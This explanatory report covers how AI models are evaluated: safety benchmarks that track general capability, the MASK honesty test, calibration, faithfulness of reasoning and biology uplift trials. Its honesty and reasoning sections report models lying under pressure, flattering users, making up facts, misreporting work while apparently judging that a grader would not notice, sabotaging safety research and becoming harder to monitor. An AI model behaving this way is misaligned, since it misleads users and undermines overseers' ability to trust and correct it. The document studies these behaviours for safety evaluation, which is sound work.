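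Burnham's second component was barely larger than chance would produce. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to video understanding, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI. Ho and colleagues summarise this profile as strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Burnham believes Anthropic chose it, because it fits the company's known focus on coding agents.

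Burnham describes two possible explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, and all a developer can do is raise it. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers pay for work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. He takes the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

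If abilities rise together because they share an underlying capability, training that improves explanation also improves exploit writing, and developers would have to rely on limiting access. If they rise together only because developers train for both, a developer could choose not to train the dangerous one. Both explanations may be partly true, and the balance may differ from one pair of abilities to another.

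### Correlations between safety tests and general ability

In *Safetywashing*, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and several universities used the general factor to examine claims of progress in safety (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The title is their term for presenting an improvement in general capability as an improvement in safety. For example, a company could train a larger model and advertise its better score on a safety benchmark, even though any larger model would have scored better.

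Their method has three steps:

1. They collected scores on 12 capability benchmarks for 26 chat models, standardised them, and calculated the first component, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance. A model's value on it is its capabilities score.
2. They scored the same models on each safety benchmark and, where necessary, reversed the scale so that a higher number always meant safer.
3. They calculated the Spearman correlation, a rank correlation, between the capabilities score and each safety score.

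For comparison, they report that the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They treated anything below 40% as low.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark or measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | +78.7% |
| Answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | +62.1% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | +81.2% |
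| Recognising moral considerations | ETHICS | +82.2% |
| Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating a user's preferred answer | Sycophancy test | −66.8% |
| Calibration | Brier score | +95.5% |
| Calibration | Root mean square error | +20.1% |
| Lacking knowledge related to biological weapons | WMDP, biology | −87.5% |
| Lacking knowledge related to chemical weapons | WMDP, chemistry | −81.1% |
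| Lacking knowledge related to cyberattacks | WMDP, cybersecurity | −86.0% |

Ren and colleagues reversed the scale of WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, so −87.5% means that more capable models knew more of the dangerous biology. Scores on TruthfulQA also rose with capability, so a beneficial ability and a dangerous one improved together. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, was worse in more capable models.

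TruthfulQA also shows that a test's name can mislead. A model can score higher on it just by knowing more facts, without becoming more honest in the sense that MASK measures.

The two calibration results differ because they use different measures. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and these two rows compare it with accuracy on MMLU, an exam of academic knowledge, rather than with the capabilities score. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so both have a calibration error of 0. But the Brier score, where lower is better, adds a term that depends on accuracy, which in this simple case is p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. The first model gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Differences in Brier score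 between models therefore mostly reflect how often they are right.

Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measured general capability. They recommended that creators of new safety tests report how strongly scores correlate with general capability, and that researchers concentrate on problems that better general models will not solve anyway. The 26 models are now old, and the sample is small. Even if all 26 had a Chatbot Arena score, a correlation of 62% would be compatible with a true value from about 30% to 80%.

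### Results on newer models

Later studies confirm parts of these findings. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability scores than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. The main results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

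Desai and colleagues also found that two benchmarks were more likely to rank models alike if they shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another model. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a subject. This is another reason to test beneficial and dangerous abilities in the same format.

Scores on different safety tests don't all rise together either. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variance, and three explained 77%. They interpreted the three as strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and the handling of requests whose harm depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless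 ones, so models that scored better on tests of refusing harmful requests often scored worse on tests of answering harmless ones. None of the eight benchmarks tested general capability, so the study does not show whether truthfulness is independent of it.

Results for agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, are less consistent. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on two knowledge tests with their behaviour. Knowledge correlated at +0.60 with success at customer service tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models, but only −0.16 in an expanded set of 40. The change may be due to chance, since its uncertainty interval included zero.

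The researchers also report that their small initial sample was misleading. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless agent records seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

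Models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on their developer. After allowing for knowledge, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and for more than half in resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. These figures are based on only a few models per developer, and the knowledge tests may have missed relevant skills. *PropensityBench* (2025) similarly reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between users' ratings of models and a measure of safe behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both had high ratings, but Gemini was much more prone to unsafe actions.

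These last results mostly concern models' behaviour, and suggest that developers can change it without changing a model's general level of capability. That is weaker than showing that developers can hold back a dangerous capability while beneficial ones grow.

### What correlations cannot settle

A correlation between abilities across existing models reflects how developers have trained them so far. Children's reading and arithmetic improve together partly because schools teach both. If a school stopped teaching arithmetic, its pupils would still learn to read well but not to divide. Similarly, developers train language models on overlapping collections of web text and code, and compete on many of the same benchmarks.

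Retraining a single model could nearly remove the correlation in the invented table. Suppose the developer of model E retrains it without any text about exploits, and its exploit-writing score falls from 20 to 5 while its other scores stay the same. The correlation between explanation and exploit writing across the five models then falls from 0.7 to 0.09. The original scores could not show whether such retraining would work. Finding out takes an experiment in which researchers change the training and compare the results, as Rathi and Radford did when they removed medical text.

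The correlation between two abilities also depends on the range of models sampled. It will be strong in a sample that runs from tiny models to the largest ones, because the largest are better at nearly everything. Among models of similar size and age, it may be weak. The same two abilities can therefore look closely linked to a regulator reviewing ten years of progress and almost unrelated to a company choosing between this month's leading models.

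The gap between two abilities can grow even when their scores are perfectly correlated, because correlation measures whether the scores move together, not how far each one moves. If three successive models score 10, 20 and 30 on explanation and 10, 11 and 12 on exploit writing, the correlation is 1, but the gap grows from 0 to 18 points.

A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues object to counting that improvement as the result of safety work. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the same model with and without a safety method. But Ren and colleagues point out that such conventions tend to lapse once a benchmark becomes popular, which is why they prefer tests designed to be independent of capability.

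A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues say. A test that scored models at random would not correlate with capability. Poor scoring rules can have similar effects. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on its main measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested, all of which could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. On another benchmark, AgentHarm, an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses, so a model can look safer by being less competent.

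## Measuring honesty and sound reasoning, and training for them

An answer key can be used to measure a model's accuracy, but not its honesty (whether it said what it believed), its calibration (whether its confidence was justified) or the soundness of its reasoning (whether its reasons support its conclusion). A model can fail on any of these even when its answer is right.

### One question and four answers

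Suppose a teacher tells his class that 1,001 is a prime number, meaning that only 1 and 1,001 divide it exactly, and then asks a language model whether he was right. He was wrong, because 1,001 is 7 × 143. Each of these four invented answers fails in only one way.

| Answer | What lies behind it | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably, with a 55% chance, because 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it." | The model has not tried 7. It is right about 55% of the time when it gives this confidence. | Accuracy |
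| "Yes, it is prime." | The model says the opposite when the question comes from someone with nothing at stake. | Honesty |
| "No, 7 divides it. I am 100% certain." | The model gives 100% confidence to every answer, and a third of its answers are wrong. | Calibration |
| "No, a number that reads the same backwards is never prime." | The model believes this rule, which is false (101 is prime). | Soundness |

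The first answer favors the wrong conclusion, but 55% is a sensible estimate for a model that has checked no further, because slightly more than half of the numbers near 1,000 that pass the same check are prime. The last answer is right by luck. A grader with only an answer key would pass the last two answers and fail the first two.

Each property also requires different evidence. An evaluator can check accuracy by comparing one answer with the truth, but testing honesty requires at least two answers from the same model, one given with a reason to lie and one without. Measuring calibration requires many answers. To judge soundness, someone has to read the model's reasons, and even then the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer.

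### How MASK tests for lying

For the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending someone to accept the statement as true. They count a model's answer to a factual question as its belief if nothing pushes it to deceive and its answers to related questions agree. This definition avoids the question of whether models believe things the way people do.

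The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 500 of which are unpublished so that the researchers can detect whether developers have tuned a model to the public ones. Each example has a proposition with a variable part, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, along with the true value, a pressure prompt and, in most cases, neutral questions about the same fact. People wrote the pressure prompts because machine-generated ones were poor and repetitive. The prompts put the model in a situation where the truth is inconvenient, such as drafting a press statement, without telling it to lie. Some ask it to stand by an earlier falsehood or to continue a draft that contains one.

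The test has four steps:

1. The researchers give the model the pressure prompt and record its statement, S.
2. They ask about the same fact three times without pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief, B. Otherwise the model has no belief on the matter.
3. A second language model works out which value of the proposition each response commits to. A phrase such as "some people say" commits to nothing and counts as evasion.
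4. A program compares the results. If S differs from B, the model lied. If B differs from the truth, the model was inaccurate.

The honesty score, 1 − P(lie), is the share of all examples in which the model did not lie. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels agreed with the automatic results 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, outside the role it had been playing, whether its earlier statements were true. Its replies matched the benchmark's results in 83.6% of the clear cases.

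### Why a low lying rate can mislead

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in early 2025 and found that they often lied. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of examples, and every model gave a plainly honest answer in fewer than half. Across 27 models, training computation had a rank correlation of 87.3% with accuracy but −59.9% with the honesty score, so larger models seem to be less honest.

The scores of individual models suggest a weaker conclusion. The honesty score in this table is 100 minus the lying rate, and all figures are percentages.

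| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Accuracy | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 23.0 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 78.6 | 55.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 | 73.4 |

Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, has the best honesty score of the three and the fewest honest answers. It scored well because it seldom had a consistent belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples in which a model had no belief, the negative correlation weakened. They also ran a stricter version, in which a model counts as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts at the same prompt. With the same examples left out, that version showed no correlation with computation. The results therefore give more support to the claim that scale alone does not make models honest than to the claim that it makes them dishonest.

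Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lying rate rose from 26.6% with one attempt to 42.1% with ten. If it had a 26.6% chance of lying on every attempt at every prompt, it would have lied at least once in ten attempts on about 95% of examples. It must therefore lie almost every time in some situations and almost never in others, so its average rate on one set of prompts may be a poor guide to its rate on another.

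MASK covers only false statements about checkable facts, so a model that misleads people by omission would pass. It also assumes that the model's neutral answers are sincere. A model that told everyone 1,001 was prime would count as honest but mistaken, even if it had worked out internally that the number was not prime. A developer who trained directly on the MASK score might therefore get a model that answers consistently without being honest.

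### Later scores point in different directions

Anthropic's newer models do much better on MASK. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of the company's evaluations, reports that Claude Mythos Preview was honest in 95.4% of examples, Opus 4.6 in 90.3% and Sonnet 4.6 in 89.1%. The comparable figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 73.4%, although Anthropic uses only the public examples.

The improvement has not been steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the testing document released with the model in July, reports that Opus 5 lied slightly more on MASK than Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5 did, but less than the other models compared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from September, reports a clearer decline, with Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more willing to assert things it knew to be false when a system prompt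 (the deployer's standing instructions) asked it to and the harm seemed low.

Yet Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more honest than its predecessors in an automated audit. One model probes another in about 4,100 simulated sessions, and a judge model scores the behaviour. Mythos 5.1 flattered users less and made fewer false claims to have finished a task. The results can differ because MASK pressures models to lie, while much of the audit checks for deception that nobody asked for. Mythos 5.1 may therefore be more truthful than before when a programmer asks whether the tests passed, but less resistant when a shop tells it to exaggerate a product's popularity.

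It is also unclear how step-by-step reasoning affects honesty. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared 18 models from seven developers, some of them trained to reason at length. Its definition of dishonesty under pressure is close to MASK's. For strategic deception and scheming, most models were in the green zone (manageable risk), but several reasoning models were in the yellow zone (stronger precautions needed). That category combines dishonesty with sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test, so a model's zone does not show which of the two caused the result.

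The MASK results suggest the opposite for some pairs of models. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lied in 42.9% of examples, compared with 53.5% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same developer. QwQ-32B-Preview, also a reasoning model, lied in 25.2%, compared with 43.9% for Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size. But QwQ also gave fewer honest answers (20.3% against 28.7%), so its lower lying rate came from evasion or from having no consistent belief. Reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in much of their later training, so a fair test would compare the same model with its reasoning switched on and off.

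### More right answers and more wrong ones in Claude Opus 5

A model's accuracy can improve while its reliability gets worse, as happened with Claude Opus 5. Anthropic tested it on AA-Omniscience, a set of questions on 41 topics that a model must either answer from memory or abstain from answering. The net score is the share of questions answered correctly minus the share answered incorrectly. Opus 5 scored 0.49, better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It abstained less, and its rate of correct answers was 11% higher and its rate of wrong answers 6% higher.

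If these are percentage points, the change is as if Opus 5 had attempted 17 more questions in every hundred and got 11 right and 6 wrong. Its net score rises by 5 points because each wrong answer cancels one right answer. For many users, though, a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. If the harm is k times the good, a model that is right with probability p should answer only when p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% when k = 1 and 80% when k = 4, which might suit questions about drug doses. With k = 4, the change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 becomes a loss of 13 points (11 − 4 × 6). Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 only when k is below about 1.8.

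The term "hallucination rate" can add to the confusion, because the benchmark calculates it only over the questions a model didn't answer correctly. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86%. The 86% applies to the other 43% of questions, so the model gave a wrong answer to about 37% of all questions and abstained on about 6%.

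Wrong answers are less harmful if the model signals doubt, but Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Some of the evidence comes from a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. The researchers found that when the model made up facts, its internal activity often represented them as made up. They studied an early version of Opus 5, mostly in conversations that other monitoring had already flagged, so the finding does not show how often this happens.

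The usual tests don't clearly capture this kind of bluffing. It isn't quite an error, because the model has some record of its uncertainty. MASK probably wouldn't count it as a lie either, because an unsure model tends to answer neutral questions inconsistently, and MASK classifies inconsistent answers as showing no belief.

A model can do well on one test of overconfidence and still be overconfident in other situations. Anthropic also tests for overconfidence by asking models to write a command for an unfamiliar software tool after a colleague has supplied a faulty example. A careful model reads the documentation before running anything. Opus 5 earned nearly the highest possible score, better than any earlier Claude model. But the model could look up the answer in that test, whereas in AA-Omniscience it could not and had to decide whether to admit ignorance.

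Anthropic reports that the next model in the series, Mythos 5.1, followed the same pattern as Opus 5, abstaining less often than Mythos 5 and giving more right and more wrong answers. In this case the extra wrong answers roughly cancelled out the extra right ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error.

### Testing reasoning when answers are hard to check

In mathematics and programming, automatic checks can catch much bad reasoning. No such checks exist for many of the questions people most need help with, such as whether a policy will work or an argument holds. Evaluators have several substitutes for these checks.

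In forecasting tests, evaluators ask a model for the probability of events that haven't happened yet and score its answers once the outcomes are known. They often use the Brier score, which for a single question is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The model can't have memorised the answers, but the method is slow and needs many questions. Suppose a set of independent events each has a true probability of 70%. A forecaster who says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. Chance affects single results so much that it takes about 340 questions before this difference is twice its standard error. Forecasting also measures only the final probability, so a model that copied the odds from a betting market would score well without any reasoning of its own.

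Another approach is to have models judge arguments. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced models, included the dataset Language Model Conceptual Argumentation in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. The dataset consists of rated conceptual arguments, so evaluators can test reasoning on questions that no experiment or calculation will settle. However, it scores models against ratings rather than the truth, so a model can do well by learning which arguments the raters like, including the bad ones. Recognising a good argument is also easier than producing one, so a model that judges arguments well may still be unable to write good ones.

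Experts can also grade a long piece of work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 on an exercise in which teams used the model for 16 hours on research problems. One problem concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was a poor judge of what was novel or important. The card describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing barely relevant papers and treating small variations on existing work as new. Such exercises come closest to real use, but they are expensive and involve few teams, and a report's quality depends on the people as well as the model.

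Some tests examine how a model investigates a problem. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model analyses data with a hidden flaw, such as a program that records broken measurements as zero. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 all noticed every flaw, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. In another, confusing evidence makes a healthy computer look faulty, and a careless model takes it out of service. Opus 5 was right every time, but the correct decision is always to do nothing, so a model that never acted would also get full marks. Anthropic notes that the older Opus 4.7 did better than Mythos 5 because it was more hesitant, not more thorough.

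### Whether a model's explanation is the real one

An explanation that looks sound has little value if the model reached its answer in another way. Evaluators commonly test faithfulness by putting a hint in the question, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C and its explanation never mentions the note, the explanation is unfaithful. This test can detect only the influences that evaluators think to plant.

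Evaluators can also compare a model's written reasoning with what it then does. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Opus 5 by having it continue work in which an AI agent had begun to sabotage safety research. In results published by Anthropic, the institute found a mismatch between reasoning and output in 1.6% of cases for Opus 5, 5.4% for Opus 4.8 and 15.6% for Mythos 5. This comparison requires no planted hint, but it misses any influence that appears in neither the reasoning nor the output.

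The same tool that revealed the invented facts can sometimes find such an influence. In one task, an early version of Opus 5 checked expense claims and noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. In its written reasoning, the model proposed to include both and mention the overlap, but its final report gave the total with the receipt counted twice and didn't mention the overlap. The tool's descriptions of the model's internal activity included the thought that "the grader likely won't care", although nothing in the task mentioned a grader. Someone who read only the reasoning and the report would have seen that the model didn't do what it proposed, but would have found no motive. However, a model generates these descriptions, and they can be wrong.

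Tests that rely on a model's written reasoning may become less informative as models gain control over that reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning on request, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### What training can reward

If scale does not produce honesty, developers have to train for it. Ren and colleagues tried two simple methods on Llama-2, an older family of open-weight models. The easier one adds an instruction to be honest and truthful before the rest of the prompt. It raised the honesty score by 12.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.8% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The other method changes the model's internal activity. The researchers recorded it under honest and dishonest instructions, took the difference, and trained a small add-on to shift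 the model in the honest direction. This raised the score by 6.6% for the smaller model and 13.1% for the larger one, though both models still lied afterwards.

Results from developers are also encouraging, though they rarely isolate a cause. Anthropic reports marked reductions in hallucination and sycophancy from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. For Anthropic's September card, a classifier searched training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. It flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 on the same set of tasks. The classifier catches only clear cases, and the figures describe behaviour during training, where developers can watch for false reports and correct them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores so far on the company's behavioural audit, but that audit combines honesty with many other behaviours.

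Of the four properties, calibration has the clearest training target. Suppose a model's answer is right with probability p and the model states a confidence of q. Its expected Brier penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p. A model trained to reduce this penalty therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right. A reward that only counts right answers instead encourages a model to guess when it is unsure, because a guess has some chance of being rewarded, while abstaining has none.

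Sound reasoning is harder to reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the false rule about numbers that read the same backwards gets the same reward as the division by 7. If people rate the reasoning, the model may learn to be convincing, and training for persuasion can make models less accurate. Zhou and colleagues found higher levels of logic and abstraction in models trained to reason step by step, so training can improve reasoning in general. This is weaker evidence that training helps on questions without a checkable answer, because the training signal for them is poor.

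### Whether the training carries over

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training older Claude models to behave well. One method trained a model to advise users facing ethical dilemmas. Misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that put the model itself in a dilemma, in a fictional scenario where it could misbehave. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

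They also trained directly on cases like those in the test. This improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought the direct training worked as intended.

Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. He writes that alignment training, which aims to give a model the intended values and behaviour, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

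The two accounts are compatible. The direct training in *Teaching Claude Why* is an example of the narrow learning Lindsey describes, and the advice training shows that some material carries over further. The experiment gives stronger evidence than a general assessment, but only for the few cases it covers. It tested conduct in dilemmas on models that Anthropic has since replaced, and better conduct there need not mean better calibration on factual questions or sounder arguments. Lindsey's assessment is more recent and draws on wider experience, but it does not specify how often training fails to carry over.

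Developers therefore need to test honesty in situations unlike the ones they trained on. A model trained to admit when its code has failed should also be tested on questions it can't answer and instructions to mislead a customer. Mythos 5.1 became more honest in reports about its own work but less honest when instructed to deceive, so either test alone would have given the wrong impression.

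## Measuring dangerous capabilities: elicitation, uplift and thresholds

To assess dangerous capabilities, evaluators need to know what a determined person could do with the model at its best. A high score on a hard biology exam doesn't show this. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, counts a skill as dangerous only when it materially weakens a barrier between a particular actor and a particular harm. In the guide's account, a harm becomes feasible once the actor has enough expertise, money, equipment and materials, and AI can supply some of what is missing. A model that explains uranium enrichment does little for someone without centrifuges, but it could provide expertise that a state with a civilian nuclear industry lacks.

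To estimate how much a model adds to people's ability to cause harm, evaluators use automated proxy tests, probing by experts, and controlled trials that compare people with and without the model. Roughly in that order, the methods become more expensive and come closer to measuring real harm.

### Automated proxy tests

A proxy test is a safe task used in place of a dangerous one that would be unethical to set. In the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, models answer questions about laboratory problems in virology. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on such questions in the experts' own specialities. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59, compared with an expert average of 0.221.

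Such tests are cheap enough to repeat on every version of a model, and they are most informative when the model fails. If evaluators have tried hard to draw out a model's abilities and it still can't do something that any real attack of a given kind would require, they can rule out that kind of attack for now. Anthropic used a set of AI research tasks this way until recent models passed the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks.

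A pass on a proxy test is harder to interpret than a failure. Anthropic, for example, treats a good result on its sequence design test as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model can design novel biological sequences. Proxy tests also leave out the user, who may ask the wrong question or miss a wrong answer.

### Probing by experts

In red-teaming, specialists question a model at length, rephrase requests it refuses, and follow up on its answers. They can find problems that a fixed list of questions would miss. But Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that these exercises end as soon as the model produces harmful content, before anyone learns whether a user could act on it. Reports also rarely include a baseline, so an alarming answer may be one that a user could have found with a search engine.

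Experts can instead use the model for a long task, as in the 16-hour team exercise with Mythos 5.2. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants on the bacteriophage problem and 14 of 16 on a rare earths problem said they could not have finished in time without the model. These answers are participants' guesses, and measuring what would have happened without the model requires a comparison group.

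### Uplift as a ratio

Vaccaro and colleagues define harmful capability uplift as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm with an advanced model, beyond what conventional tools already allow. They measure it as

U = HAI / H,

where HAI is how well people perform with the model and H is how well they perform with only search engines, documentation and other ordinary tools. If 4 in 100 novices write a workable plan without the model and 20 in 100 do so with it, U is 5. A U of 1 means that the model makes no difference.

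They also recommend testing the model on its own. If it succeeded 30 times in 100 in this example, the novices would be using less than its full ability, and with practice they might succeed more often even if the model stayed the same.

As a ratio, U doesn't show the starting point, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% also gives a U of 5. When nobody succeeds without the model, H is 0 and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new capability, but in a small trial it may be due to chance. If the true success rate without the model is 5%, there is about a 60% chance that all ten participants in a group without it will fail, and a single success in the group with the model will then make U infinite.

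Many published trials have been small or of undisclosed size. Vaccaro and colleagues list two Anthropic trials in which people used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. U was 2.1 in one and 1.5 in the other, and only the higher figure was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend choosing the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a U of 5, and recruiting enough people to detect it at least 95% of the time. Missing a real danger is worse here than raising a false alarm, although most social scientists worry more about false alarms.

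### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless type used in gene therapy. Staff set the goals but gave no protocols, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

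The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). That gives a U of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. Of the people who had them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those who didn't. For 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with the models than without them. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated U at about 1.4 for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

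Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but at the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But both intervals end well below 5, so the trial is fair evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices five times as successful.

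Models from the same period helped much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices did not elicit the models' full capabilities. CSIS cites another study, in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Because 4.7 is a ratio of odds, U is lower. If 20% had succeeded without the model, 54% would have succeeded with it, a U of 2.7.

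### Why the laboratory result may not last

One explanation for the difference is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to convey in text. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice also played a part. They reread the chat transcripts and notebooks for the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them. In the original analysis, 56 participants with models had requested the right pieces and only 12 of them had succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the lab work. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. The success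 rate for the lab work could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

The 29 participants may also have been more able than the rest, so the 41% figure may not apply to everyone. Still, new models can supply better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poor prompts better, so the low uplift in 2025 is weak evidence about current models.

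Such a trial would not measure harm directly, even if it found a large uplift. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the steps separately instead of as one project. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is informed opinion, but it shows that risk need not rise in proportion to uplift. Trials also report averages over volunteers, whereas an attack may need only one unusually capable and persistent person.

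Researchers can measure beneficial uplift in the same way. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight working hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's final performance after about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast. This pilot had no group without AI, so 1.8 is not U as Vaccaro and colleagues define it. Parallel trials on helpful and harmful tasks, with the same kinds of people and comparison groups, would come closer to measuring the gap in a single unit.

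### Danger at its ceiling, helpfulness in everyday use

Evaluators usually try to measure the most dangerous things a model can do, using strong elicitation and turning safeguards off. Attackers can try many prompts, add tools and keep whichever answer works. Safeguards can fail, attackers can steal a model's weights, and people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. Testing without accounting for any of this would underestimate the danger.

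For its chemical and biological tests of Opus 5, Anthropic used several snapshots from training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, then reported the highest score on each test. Most other results in the document come from the final model with its safeguards. The highest score is partly luck, so it tends to overstate ability. If five versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the best of the five will be about 3.5 points too high on average. Overestimating dangerous abilities by this much is reasonable as a precaution, but the helpfulness scores are not inflated in the same way.

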